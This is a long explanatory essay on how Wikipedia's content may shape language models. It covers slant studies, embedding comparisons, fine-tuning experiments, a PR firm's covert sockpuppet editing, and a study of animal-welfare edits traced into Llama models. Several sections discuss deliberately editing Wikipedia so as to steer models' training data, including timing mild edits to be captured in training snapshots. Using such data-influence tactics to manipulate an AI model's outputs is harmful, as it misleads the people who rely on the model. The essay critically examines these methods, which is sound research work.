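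The choice of annotator can greatly change the result. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four newer models rate whole articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 35% of the Wikipedia articles as neutral, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 90% as neutral. The models rarely disagreed about the direction of a bias, but they may make the same mistakes, and the researchers didn't compare their ratings with those of human raters. An annotator trained on Wikipedia may also have learned what a neutral tone is partly from Wikipedia itself.

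On average, the four models rated Wikipedia's articles as slightly more favorable to politicians whose parties support LGBT equality and immigration. The ratings did not differ significantly between the economic left and right. Ideology explained little of the variation in the ratings, so it poorly predicted how any particular article treated its subject.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a program that estimates whether the writer of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. They applied it to biographies of 1,022 American politicians with voting records in Congress. The more conservatively a politician had voted, the more conservative the writer of the Wikipedia biography seemed. This looks like the opposite of Rozado's result, but both could be right because the program can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone's position,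 as Koch and Posztos acknowledge. An article can explain a senator's case against abortion at length and still be harsh about the senator.

### Wikipedia against Britannica

Before language models could label text, researchers measured slant by counting phrases that are much more common in one party's congressional speeches than in the other's. For example, "estate tax" is typical of Democrats and "death tax" of Republicans. An article's slant is negative if its phrases are more typical of Democrats and positive if they are more typical of Republicans. Its bias is the distance of its slant from zero, so two articles with slants of −0.2 and +0.2 have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.2.

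This method could make a writer with no politics look like a Democrat for using "estate tax," which is the tax's legal name. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) largely avoided this problem by comparing 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica articles on the same topics, since Britannica's writers would presumably use the legal name too.

Wikipedia's articles leaned more Democratic than Britannica's and were more biased. But they were much longer, and bias per word hardly differed. The gap in bias was smaller for articles that editors had revised more often. Britannica is not a neutral standard either, so the comparison can't show which encyclopedia is right.

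An earlier study by the same researchers followed Wikipedia's political articles over time. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, the original Democratic slant faded mainly because newer articles were less slanted or leaned the other way. Revisions to existing articles contributed only slightly. Both findings can be true if revision reduces slant but few articles are revised enough.

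The mix of editors may matter as well as the number of revisions. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of a study published in 2019, estimated editors' politics from how much text they had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. It compared the spread of views among each article's editors with the article's quality, as scored by a Wikimedia program. Articles with politically mixed editors scored higher, most clearly on politics but also on social issues and science. Editors in mixed groups argued more on talk pages, but they made fewer toxic comments and cited Wikipedia's policies more often.

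For political articles, a one-unit increase in the spread of editors' views multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by nearly 19. But one unit is the largest spread possible on the study's scale, and the spread among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 1.3.

The study also has two weaknesses as evidence about slant. People who edit articles about conservatism aren't necessarily conservative, and among the 28 survey respondents used for that check, estimated politics correlated only weakly with party (0.35). The quality program doesn't measure neutrality, so a long, well-organized but slanted article could score highly. A further study could check whether the gap Rozado found is smaller in articles with politically mixed editors. If it were, even among equally prominent politicians, editors would be a more likely cause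 than events.

### The match with OpenAI's model

Rozado used embeddings to look for Wikipedia's pattern in AI. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or piece of text. A program learns these numbers from the contexts in which words appear. The list works like an arrow, and words that appear in similar contexts get arrows pointing in similar directions.

Suppose each list had just two numbers, with an invented Senator Ash at (3, 1), "honest" at (2, 1) and "corrupt" at (−1, 2). Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and compares their directions. It is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ash scores 0.99 with "honest" and −0.14 with "corrupt", so the name is associated with honesty. This needn't mean that anyone praised Ash, since association can come from the topic alone. A senator famous for prosecuting corrupt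 officials could easily end up close to "corrupt".

Rozado trained word embeddings, which represent each word as 300 numbers, on all of English Wikipedia. For each group, he combined the left-leaning names into one point and the right-leaning names into another, then measured how close each point was to 878 positive and 878 negative words. He also calculated the associations in text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI embedding model, and found a "mild-to-moderate" correlation with those from Wikipedia. In a shorter article for City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, he called the similarity "slight" and the evidence "preliminary".

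This evidence shows a resemblance, which a common cause could explain. OpenAI's training text presumably includes Wikipedia, but also much journalism about the same politicians. Rozado acknowledges that something else may have influenced both Wikipedia and the model, though he thinks influence from Wikipedia is the most likely explanation. He argues that OpenAI's models could hardly have shaped Wikipedia's text by 2022, which is a good argument against reverse influence but doesn't rule out a common cause.

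A useful control would be to train a third set of embeddings on newspapers. If OpenAI's associations matched the newspapers as well as they matched Wikipedia, the correlation would give no reason to single out Wikipedia.

Even if a model inherits Wikipedia's associations, they might not affect what a chatbot tells people. Rozado describes embeddings as a critical component of ChatGPT, but OpenAI offers text-embedding-3-large as a separate product for tasks such as search. He also mentions that models don't seem to show strong political preferences on questionnaires right after pretraining, when they would have processed most of their Wikipedia text. Strong preferences appear after developers train them further to be useful assistants. This doesn't fit his explanation well, though he adds that models are hard to test before that further training.

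### Training models on different political text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, show why a common cause is plausible. They sampled the data used to train three families of open models and used language models to classify each document's politics. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every data set, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in pretraining and by 4.5 and 6.3 to one in two sets used for later training.

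Most of this can't come from Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia supplied only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, while about 6% of the documents sampled from that data leaned left or right. Another of the data sets, RefinedWeb, had a left-to-right ratio of 2.3 to one even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's pages. A model could therefore learn left-leaning views from the rest of the web.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the data with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, but they stress that it doesn't establish cause. Experiments can, and *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reported that further training two early models on left- or right-leaning text generally moved them in the same direction as the text. Those texts were chosen for their partisanship, though, so the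 experiment provides little evidence about the effect of an encyclopedia that aims for neutrality.

The closest test of Wikipedia itself appeared in November 2026. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) further trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia. They trained separate copies on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model from the company xAI.

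The models then debated simulated users who gave left- or right-leaning reasons for their views. Users on both sides defended the same positions, so a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdened workers and a right-leaning one because it expanded the state. The researchers measured how much more often a model accepted the left-leaning user's argument after five turns.

| Model | No extra training | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
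|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 points | 13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 points | 8.6 points | 0.1 points |

The choice of encyclopedia clearly affected the models. Because the experiment deliberately varied the training text, it shows that a model can pick up political tendencies from encyclopedia articles. But Wikipedia didn't push the models to the left. Both favored left-leaning users less after training on it than before, although for the smaller model the difference could be chance.

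This is some evidence against the idea that Wikipedia makes models lean left. It isn't decisive, because Qwen3 had probably already trained on Wikipedia, and training on it again may have a different effect. Extra training on any dry reference text might also make a model less receptive to left-leaning arguments, and the researchers had no politically neutral text for comparison. They also didn't test whether a model speaks more harshly of Republicans than of Democrats, which was Rozado's question.

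No published experiment seems to have compared the politics of a model pretrained with Wikipedia and one pretrained without it. The results would be hard to interpret, since removing Wikipedia would remove facts along with any slant. A more informative experiment would keep the facts but make the tone slightly warmer in articles on a random half of politicians and slightly cooler in the rest. If a model trained on the edited articles described the first half more favorably, the difference would have come from the wording alone.

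## Portland Communications: undisclosed paid editing

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, reported in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (January 2026) that the public relations firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to edit Wikipedia for its clients. The edits concerned Qatar, one side in Libya's power struggle, and a farming program in Africa that the Gates Foundation funds. Editors mostly argued over the Daily Mail and Gaza in public, where anyone could answer them, but someone working for a secret client can change an article without that debate.

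### The firm, the contractor and the 26 accounts

Portland's Wikipedia editing had already attracted attention in 2012, when a British member of Parliament found that the firm had tried to remove Stella Artois, a client's beer, from a page listing the meanings of "wife-beater", which is British slang for the drink. Portland said at the time that it had edited openly and within the rules. The Bureau reports that Portland later used a middleman to hide its involvement. One former employee recalled, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught."

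The middleman was a company called Web3 Consulting. The Bureau linked it to 26 sockpuppets, accounts that one person secretly runs while posing as several people.

The investigation took a year and a half. Six former Portland employees who had been involved in some of the work talked to the Bureau, which spent months winning their trust because PR staff usually sign nondisclosure agreements. Reporters could check what sources like these say against Wikipedia's records. As the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* (2021) explains, the site makes every article's revision history and each user's actions public. A reporter who hears that Portland worked on a client's article can look for matching edits, see which account made them, and list that account's other edits. If the account also edited articles about other Portland clients, the story becomes much more believable.

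The revision history reliably shows what changed and when, but it identifies editors only by username. The link to Portland depends more on the accounts of former employees, whom the Bureau did not name. Portland gave the Bureau no comment. It later said that it did not endorse editing Wikipedia, that the practice was never widespread among its employees, and that current staff don't do it. In that statement, Portland did not deny that the editing had happened. The Gates Foundation also helps fund the Bureau, which therefore had a reason to go easy on the farming program, but the Bureau reported those edits anyway.

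### The missing evaluation

The program is AGRA, formerly the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, a nonprofit in Nairobi that promotes commercial seeds and fertilizers. The Gates and Rockefeller foundations set it up in 2006. One of its aims was to double productivity and incomes for 30 million small-farm households by 2020. That year Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, compared AGRA's goals with national farming data and reported that it was failing to meet them.

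In The Elephant's *AGRA exposed for censoring criticism of its green revolution* (2026), Wise describes later Wikipedia edits by two accounts. Abelina Müller folded the article's section on AGRA's goals into a new one headed "Stretegy" (sic) and changed the deadline for the goals from 2020 to 2021. Sw33t3stCl3mentin3 deleted the "Evaluation" section, which included Wise's findings, and added a "Publications" section that listed only AGRA's own reports.

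Wise has an obvious stake in this, but a donor-funded evaluation by the consulting firm Mathematica later supported his main point. It concluded in 2022 that AGRA had not met its headline goal of increasing incomes and food security for 9 million smallholders. The sockpuppet had therefore removed relevant research on whether a billion-dollar program worked, and no better evidence had overturned that research.

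The new deadline, 2021, is more debatable. The article now cites a research center's blog post for that date, so AGRA may have had a later plan that ran until then. Even an accurate edit like this can mislead, because a reader in late 2020 would have thought AGRA had another year.

It is unclear who ordered the edits. AGRA and the Gates Foundation were both Portland clients. According to U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, AGRA confirmed that it had hired Portland but said it had no knowledge of Web3 and that its own communications staff were supposed to handle any authorized updates. The Gates Foundation said it was not involved in any effort to edit pages related to AGRA.

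Claire Wilmot, the Bureau's reporter, said Wikipedia's editors quickly restored the deleted research after her story appeared. But in late 2026, the Wikipedia article cited neither Wise's study nor Mathematica's, though it included several critics' objections and mentioned the Bureau's findings. It also stated in Wikipedia's voice that 9 million households were "witnessing increased food security" through AGRA's work, in a section marked as out of date. Nobody has shown that a paid editor wrote that sentence, and neglect could explain why it is still there.

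### The missing court case

In July 2019 eight Syrian refugees sued two Qatari businessmen and Doha Bank in London. They alleged that the defendants had helped fund Jabhat al-Nusra, an Islamist armed group in Syria's civil war. That October, while the case was pending, the network removed mentions of it from Wikipedia. Al Arabiya (2020) reported that another 330 Syrians then filed a similar claim.

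Neither case succeeded, and the allegations remain unproven. The first effectively ended in July 2024 after its claims had been dismissed or abandoned, according to The National (2026). A judge later dismissed the second, saying the claimants had abandoned any intention of pursuing it "for an unacceptable period of time".

An honest editor could have defended removing the case, because Wikipedia is strict about contentious claims concerning living people and the lawsuit was three months old in October 2019. Another could have kept a sentence reporting the claim and the defendants' response, then added the result in 2024. Either way, the secrecy was wrong, because other volunteers would have examined the removal more carefully if they had known a PR contractor was behind it.

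### Why some edits last

In July 2021 someone without an account deleted a long "Critiques" section from the AGRA article. The section covered genetically modified crops, dependence on chemicals and the Gates Foundation's influence. Volunteers restored it the same day. The Bureau did not connect this deletion with Web3, but it is useful to compare it with the edits that lasted.

An edit lasts until somebody notices it and cares enough to do something about it. Volunteers who screen recent changes can easily spot a long deletion by an unregistered user, but a few reordered sentences with a new footnote look like routine maintenance, and a volunteer would have to know the subject to see the problem. Checking citations doesn't help much either, because the page doesn't show where a source was deleted.

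Most of the edits about Qatar were of this quieter kind. The network added caveats to negative press coverage or buried it under material more favorable to the state. Every sentence in such an article could be true and properly sourced. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that "small, incremental changes are likely to stick for longer." In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), he says that such edits make a narrative seem credible because people hardly notice them.

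AGRA's missing evaluation only partly fits this explanation, because deleting a whole section is not a small change. The deletion may have lasted because a registered account made it and put another section in its place. Few people may have been watching the article, which ranked near the bottom of Wikipedia's quality ratings. One pair of deletions isn't enough to tell which of these factors mattered most.

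Wikipedia blocked accounts from the network in 2020, but sockpuppets were still changing the AGRA page in 2021. The network as a whole came to light in 2024. Blocking an account leaves its old edits in place until someone reviews them. According to Wise, editors reversed the AGRA changes only after the Bureau published its story in January 2026.

In March 2026 Elon Musk endorsed a post claiming that the investigation had exposed Wikipedia as "corrupt to its core". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism called this a complete distortion and said its story had shown how difficult undisclosed paid editing is. The Bureau's reading is more convincing, because Portland needed a contractor with a string of fake accounts and Wikipedia still caught the network. But undisclosed paid editing is probably easier on neglected articles, where a deletion can last for years, than on closely watched ones.

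Nobody knows how much paid editing remains hidden. Wilmot thinks she found only a small part of it, though she examined just one network and found no significant Web3 edits to pages about Bill Gates or the Gates Foundation. Wikipedia's editors have uncovered larger operations, including one in 2015 that used 381 accounts to extort money from businesses. Exposed operations are a poor basis for estimating how many remain undetected.

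### The disclosure rule

Since June 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use have required paid editors to disclose their "employer, client, and affiliation", for example on their user page or the talk page, as The Register's *Wikipedia insists paid editors reveal their bits in public* (2014) reported. A separate guideline strongly discourages them from editing articles directly, so they should suggest changes for other editors to consider. These rules are a little looser than The Elephant and U.S. Right to Know suggest. Both describe them as prohibiting organizations and their paid consultants from editing articles about themselves.

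Web3's sockpuppets broke the terms of use by hiding their client. If AGRA's staff had edited the article and disclosed their employer, they would have gone against the guideline but met the disclosure requirement.

The disclosure requirement has some deliberate gaps. Under the Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure*, a professor whose university pays them to write about it must disclose the payment, but one on an ordinary salary whose university merely encourages staff to contribute to Wikipedia doesn't have to. The rule also applies to payment rather than motive, so people who openly edit for a cause, as the Pro-Animal Wikipedians do, can comply with it.

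Enforcement is harder. When the rule was new, The Signpost (2014) warned that it was so broad that the foundation would have to enforce it selectively or catch well-meaning editors. The foundation's FAQ recommends a warning before a block and reminds editors that they may not publish other people's personal details. This privacy rule protects volunteers from harassment, but it makes it harder to show in public that an account belongs to a PR firm. A blocked contractor can also open another account. According to a discussion on the Wikimedia Foundation's *Talk:Terms of use*, the foundation's 2023 draft of new terms included binding "Marketing Company Mediation", which suggests that blocks alone hadn't been enough.

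Readers may not see an editor's disclosure, even an honest one. In 2012 a Munich court ruled that a company's edits to a German Wikipedia article were covert advertising, partly because readers can't be expected to search user and talk pages for an editor's affiliations. If developers train a language model only on the text of articles, its training data won't include disclosures made on those pages.

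### What duration means for a model

The longer an edit lasts, the more likely it is to enter training data. If developers copied Wikipedia every 180 days, an edit made at a random time and left up for 30 days would have a one in six chance of appearing in a copy. The "Critiques" deletion, which volunteers reversed the same day, would have had a chance of less than one in 180.

An edit that stands for at least 180 days will be copied at least once. One that stands for four years will be in eight or nine copies, almost 50 times as many on average as an edit that stands for 30 days. A PR firm that wants to influence AI therefore has good reason to prefer a mild change that lasts to a dramatic one that volunteers soon undo.

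Real developers don't copy Wikipedia on such a regular schedule. The evaluation section was apparently still missing from AGRA's article in March 2023, the date of Olmo 3's copy, so Olmo 3 probably learned from the altered article. Anyone could check whether the section was missing by opening the March 2023 version in the article's history. The calculation also assumes that edits begin at random times, but someone who knew when developers would copy Wikipedia could time an edit to be included.

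When editors restored the AGRA research in 2026, chatbots that look up the live article could use it almost immediately, but a model trained on the 2023 text did not change.

No one has shown that any of these edits affected a model's answers. Wilmot told Wise that Wikipedia is among the top two sources of training data for language models. That can't be true of Olmo 3 by volume. More importantly, a model can learn about AGRA's missed targets from Wise's paper, Mathematica's report or the news coverage of either, so removing mention of them from Wikipedia may make no difference to its answers. Such edits are more likely to affect answers about a little-known company or official, when Wikipedia is one of the few detailed sources a model has seen.

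Researchers could easily test the effect on chatbots that look up Wikipedia while answering. They could give a chatbot the AGRA article from just before or just after the evaluation section disappeared, and ask each time whether AGRA had met its goals. Some runs should also include Mathematica's report, because a chatbot that receives it has little need for Wikipedia's summary.

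## Pro-Animal Wikipedians: tracing 125 edits into language models

Portland's contractors hid what they did, so nobody has a complete list of their edits to test on a language model. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians (PAW), volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to Wikipedia, keep a record of their edits. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used that record to look for the edits' influence on two of Meta's Llama models. They concluded that 125 edits by a few people had already shaped how the most advanced models handle animal welfare.

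Their experiments support the much weaker claim that a small model trained on passages about animal welfare picks up something from them. No one yet knows whether PAW's edits changed any chatbot's answers.

Gnauck belongs to PAW, and Brazilek works for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. The paper recommends Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence AI, so its authors had reason to hope for a positive result. They disclose these ties and offer their data on request.

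### What the volunteers add

PAW's 125 edits cover 115 articles, mostly about companies, politicians and institutions connected to farming or food. The paper replaces their names with labels such as "Restaurant A". *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary that the paper's authors helped publish on the Effective Altruism Forum, names several of them, including McDonald's, the late US senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank.

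One edit concerns Olive Garden, an American restaurant chain. According to its Wikipedia article, the parent company, Darden, promised in 2016 to stop using eggs from caged hens in its US restaurants by 2018. A campaign group criticized Darden's slow progress in 2022, and later that year the company extended the promise to its restaurants abroad, with a 2027 deadline. Each statement has a source, and the passage includes the company's response as well as the criticism. PAW's volunteers follow Wikipedia's sourcing rules, but they choose additions to make animal welfare more prominent.

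### Do the passages match the questions?

An attribution method called TrackStar scores a passage by comparing its gradient with a question's gradient. A text's gradient is the list of changes to a model's internal numbers that would make the text more predictable. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the passage would also make the question more predictable, so the passage gets a high score.

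Brazilek and colleagues paired 36 PAW passages with 36 other sections from the same articles, such as a company's history or finances. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 about other matters, such as how many stores a supermarket chain has. For each question, TrackStar used the gradients of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to rank all 72 passages.

PAW's passages made up 68% of the top five for welfare questions and 52% for the others, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Each pair came from one article, so the result can't be due to PAW picking more famous companies.

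That result could easily come from the topic, though. All 36 PAW passages are about animal welfare, so any of them loosely fits any welfare question. The other 36 cover menus, finances and store locations, so only a few would fit a question about stores. Presumably, 36 passages about labor disputes would have done well on questions about strikes. A plain keyword search for "animal welfare" might have beaten 68%. The paper doesn't report how often the Olive Garden passage came first for questions about Olive Garden's hens, which would have been more informative.

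TrackStar also scores any text it receives, whether or not the model trained on it. The 68% therefore shows that Llama's gradients for welfare passages and welfare questions are similar, but it isn't evidence that Llama learned about animal welfare from PAW.

### What if a passage had been missing?

A second method, MAGIC, estimates what would have happened if a model had never trained on a particular passage. This required the researchers to do the training themselves, so they took a smaller finished model, Llama 3.2 1B, and gave it some extra training, called fine-tuning. They used 118 PAW passages (seven of the 125 records were empty) and 118 random passages from WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The model went through the passages once, in batches of four, and was adjusted slightly after each batch, 59 times in all.

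MAGIC then works backwards through those adjustments to estimate how much worse the model would predict a question if it had not trained on a given passage. The order of training affects the estimate, so the researchers repeated this with five random orders. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages for welfare questions were PAW's. For the other questions, PAW had four to six of the top ten, about what chance would give.

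The estimates themselves seem sound. The researchers checked them by leaving out groups of passages, and the predicted ranking was perfect in all ten runs. (They quote a p-value below 10⁻²³ for each run, which can't be right if each compared only five groups, since five items fall into perfect order by chance once in 120 tries. Ten perfect results out of ten are still convincing.)

Passages about animal welfare helped the model with questions about animal welfare more than random passages did, but a press release or a farming magazine might have helped just as much. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a comparison with welfare text by other writers to tell whether PAW's treatment of the subject made any difference.

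A test of inheritance needs to compare each article with its own version from before PAW edited it. The researchers decided against this because the old and new versions share names and some subject matter, which would have made the two groups harder to separate. They used random text about other subjects instead, which can't replace that comparison.

MAGIC also apparently measured how well the model predicted the wording of the questions, since the paper describes no answers to them. A model that has just trained on 118 passages about animal welfare will assign a higher probability to the words "animal welfare" in a question, but it might still give the same answer as before.

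### Training on one set or the other

The last experiment used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, find the geometric mean, and divide 1 by the result:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. A lower perplexity is better. Here the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

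The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the 118 PAW passages and another on the 118 random ones, then measured both copies' perplexity on each kind of text.

| Model | Welfare passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 1B | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on PAW's passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper's headline figure is a 32% drop in perplexity after training on PAW's text (8.4 versus 12.4). Compared with the original model, the drop is 29%. Training on random passages lowered perplexity on random passages by nearly as much, 26%.

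According to the abstract, the welfare text in this test was "held-out", meaning that the model hadn't trained on it, but the description of the method doesn't support this. The researchers trained each copy on all 118 passages of one kind and then tested it on "both text sets", and they don't mention setting any aside. The result for the random passages also looks suspicious. Those passages have little subject matter in common, so training on some of them shouldn't help much with the rest, except perhaps by teaching the model the collection's formatting. The most likely explanation is that each copy did well on passages it had already seen.

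This experiment is an intervention, but training a model on a text nearly always improves its predictions of that text, as training is designed to do. The paper's subtitle refers to "LLM values", but none of the experiments measured a value or an opinion. Brazilek and colleagues say that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot tells people.

### Were the edits there in time?

Five passages ranked in MAGIC's top ten for welfare questions in at least three of the five training orders. They covered Olive Garden's eggs, Feinstein's record on farm animals, a New Zealand committee's review of pig farming, the African Development Bank's loans to intensive farms, and a promise about cage-free eggs by New World, a New Zealand supermarket chain. The researchers noticed that these passages contain specific dates, organizations and commitments, while scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's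 position ranked lower. It's a reasonable hunch that such details may matter, but they formed it after seeing the results. They could easily test it by rewriting the same passage with and without the details.

At least two of the five are probably too recent to have been in either Llama model's pretraining data. Meta released both models in 2024. The sentence about the African Development Bank cites a newspaper article from September 2025, and the footnotes to the Olive Garden passage show that an editor looked up its sources in May 2025. Earlier versions may have existed. The paper doesn't date any of the edits, but Wikipedia's revision histories would show when they were made.

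This affects the researchers' claim that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini have already learned from PAW's work, but not the fine-tuning experiments, where the researchers supplied the text. Those models probably trained on the articles that PAW edited, but GPT-4 came out in 2023 and can't have learned from a passage written in 2025, though models released in 2026 may well have.

In late 2026, the Wikipedia article on the New World chain contained nothing about eggs, though an editor may have moved the egg passage to another page. Brazilek and colleagues say PAW's edits survived standard editorial review, but Wikipedia doesn't require every edit to pass a review.

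### The dilution argument

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect is two to five times weaker in the largest models than in their own setup. They accept that it might be 15 to 30 times weaker, on the reasoning that any one document should matter less the more text a model trains on.

Their formula makes a document's influence proportional to *w* × *e* / *N*, where *w* is the extra weight that developers give Wikipedia, *e* is the number of times the model trains on it, and *N* is the total number of training tokens. For a large model, they assume 15 trillion tokens, with *w* and *e* both equal to 3. For their own setup, they assume 1 trillion tokens and no extra weight or repetition. A document's influence is therefore diluted in the large model by a factor of 15 / (3 × 3), or about 1.7, relative to their setup. They raise this factor to between two and five without a further calculation.

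But MAGIC and the perplexity test measured the effect of fine-tuning on at most 236 passages, not a trillion tokens. If the passages averaged 300 tokens, they total about 71,000 tokens, and the same formula gives a dilution of about 24 million. That figure is only illustrative, because fine-tuning and pretraining may not follow the same formula. But it shows that the estimate of two to five depends on a starting point unrelated to what the researchers measured.

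The effect was also small, even though each passage made up 1/236 of the training text. On average, removing a PAW passage worsened the model's predictions of welfare questions more than removing a random one did, but the difference in perplexity was only 0.3% to 0.4%, if MAGIC's scores are averages per token, as is usual.

The arithmetic has problems even if one accepts the trillion tokens. It gives Wikipedia extra weight in the large model but not in Llama. If Meta also gave Wikipedia extra weight, as "Pro-Animal Wikipedians" says every known developer does, the advantage cancels out and the dilution moves back towards 15. The two factors of three may also count the same thing twice, because developers usually give a source extra weight by repeating it. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times in total. Using 3.4 instead of 9 gives a dilution of 4.4, which is still within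 the paper's range. But Olmo 3's developers used only about two-thirds of their encyclopedic text, and a 15-trillion-token model trained on the same share would have a dilution of about 22.

The paper's other arguments don't involve arithmetic. One is that news stories, trade magazines and press releases report the same promises and criticisms as PAW's edits, so they appear many times in a large model's training data. This is a good reason to expect the model to have learned about Olive Garden's eggs, but a poor reason to credit PAW, since the model could have learned the same thing from the press.

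They also argue that PAW's passages sit in articles about well-known companies, which helps a model connect the companies with animal welfare. But a few sentences in one article are a tiny part of the text about McDonald's in a model's training data. PAW probably has a better chance of influencing models' answers about the New Zealand committee.

Their best point is that larger models memorize more of their training text. A large model might therefore retain a little-known fact from a single Wikipedia article, even after training on trillions of tokens. If so, some of PAW's edits would affect the models people use, but this has to be tested on those edits and models.

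### Better tests

Two readers who replied to *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* suggested ways to do this. One proposed comparing a model's knowledge of claims that are on Wikipedia with its knowledge of claims that aren't, matched for how likely they are to be true and how often they appear elsewhere. Good matches would be hard to find because editors tend to add claims that people already consider important.

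The other reader suggested finding a model trained on about half of PAW's edits and testing it on all of them. The later edits may concern later events, which the model couldn't know about from any source, so the test should use only events from well before its training data ended. Darden's 2016 promise is a good example because the trade press reported it at the time, while the Wikipedia passage apparently dates from 2025. If a model from 2024 can describe the promise, it didn't need PAW to learn about it.

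PAW could run the most convincing test itself. It could plan 200 more edits, make a randomly chosen half of them now, and save the rest until the next generation of models had finished training. Researchers could then turn off web search and ask those models about the content of all 200 edits. Because the edits were split at random, a clear difference between the two halves would show the edits' effect, including the effect of other websites copying Wikipedia.

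### Does open advocacy distort an article or complete it?

Unlike Portland, PAW has no secret client and doesn't hide its purpose, but some readers of the forum summary still objected. One said that Wikipedia exists to describe subjects neutrally and isn't a propaganda tool. Another accepted the study's reasoning but thought the strategy was morally wrong unless the ends justify the means. This reader added that a model's worldview would lean towards the views of whoever last edited an article before developers copied it.

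PAW's defenders replied that its volunteers use reliable sources and neutral language, and that their additions make articles more balanced. One pointed to the article on Assured Food Standards, which runs the Red Tractor label for British food. The article describes repeated cases of animal abuse on farms that carried the label, though the defender didn't know whether PAW had added them. Without them, the article would be less accurate about the scheme, whatever the motives of the person who added them.

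Wikipedia's rules partly support each side. Molly White, in *Wikipedia FAQ*, quotes the ban on advocacy, which she describes as using the site "to promote personal beliefs or agendas at the expense" of its other aims. If an edit has to harm those aims to count as advocacy, a volunteer with an agenda who adds something that belongs in the article hasn't broken the rule. Editors also can't read motives reliably, and most people who write about a subject for free care about it.

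The due weight rule is a better test than motive, and its result depends on the article. Abuse on certified farms bears directly on whether a certification scheme works, so it deserves space. Hens are a smaller part of what reliable sources report about Olive Garden. Its article now has five sentences on animal welfare and antibiotics, which seems proportionate given that it has more than twice as many on a hedge fund's campaign against the management.

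Balance across all 115 articles is harder to judge than any single passage. Each passage might deserve its place, but coverage of the food industry as a whole will become unbalanced if nobody adds equally well-sourced material about low food prices or farm jobs. An editor who searches only for criticism of a company's treatment of animals will usually find some. The fair remedy is for other people to add what is missing, because removing accurate passages based on who wrote them would leave readers knowing less. PAW would have little basis for objecting if poultry farmers added material under the same rules.

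Recruiting editors is riskier than editing because Wikipedia forbids people to bring in supporters to influence its decisions. One reader warned that PAW could break this rule. Another replied that the rule concerns disputes and doesn't stop anyone from inviting newcomers to improve articles. Both may be right, since on this reading PAW could invite ten people to write about farming but would break the rule if it sent them to a talk page to save a disputed sentence.

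A public call for edits can harm editors who had nothing to do with it. The forum post *Mech interp wiki page and why you should edit Wikipedia* urged readers to contribute. Someone then cited the post as the cause of a conflict of interest, on the talk page of the article about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. An editor who had written much of that article before the post appeared complained that others were now removing some of the work, and wondered whether the forum discussion was the reason.

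The Washington Examiner's hostile article *Wikipedia donations go toward paying liberal activists to rewrite articles* reports that Art+Feminism, which received roughly $405,000 from the Wikimedia Foundation between 2024 and 2025, also wants to use Wikipedia's influence on AI models, as PAW does. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that several hundred well-placed edits would strengthen PAW's influence. An editor who follows that advice has a reason to choose articles for their likely effect on models instead of for what their readers lack. The two aims will often lead to the same edit, but when they don't, an editor following the advice would put influencing models first, an aim that Wikipedia's rules don't recognize.

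## Croatian Wikipedia and the Holocaust in Poland: when a small group controls the articles

Any other editor can change or remove the passages that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians add. That safeguard failed on Croatian Wikipedia, where a few administrators controlled the site from at least 2011 to 2020 and blocked people who objected. Two historians argue that it also failed in English Wikipedia's articles on the Holocaust in Poland, although the editors they accuse never ran the site.

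### How a few administrators took over Croatian Wikipedia

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, but each language has had its own Wikipedia since 2003, alongside an older Serbo-Croatian edition. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people, including five from the Croatian edition and four from the Serbian one, about how the editions later developed.

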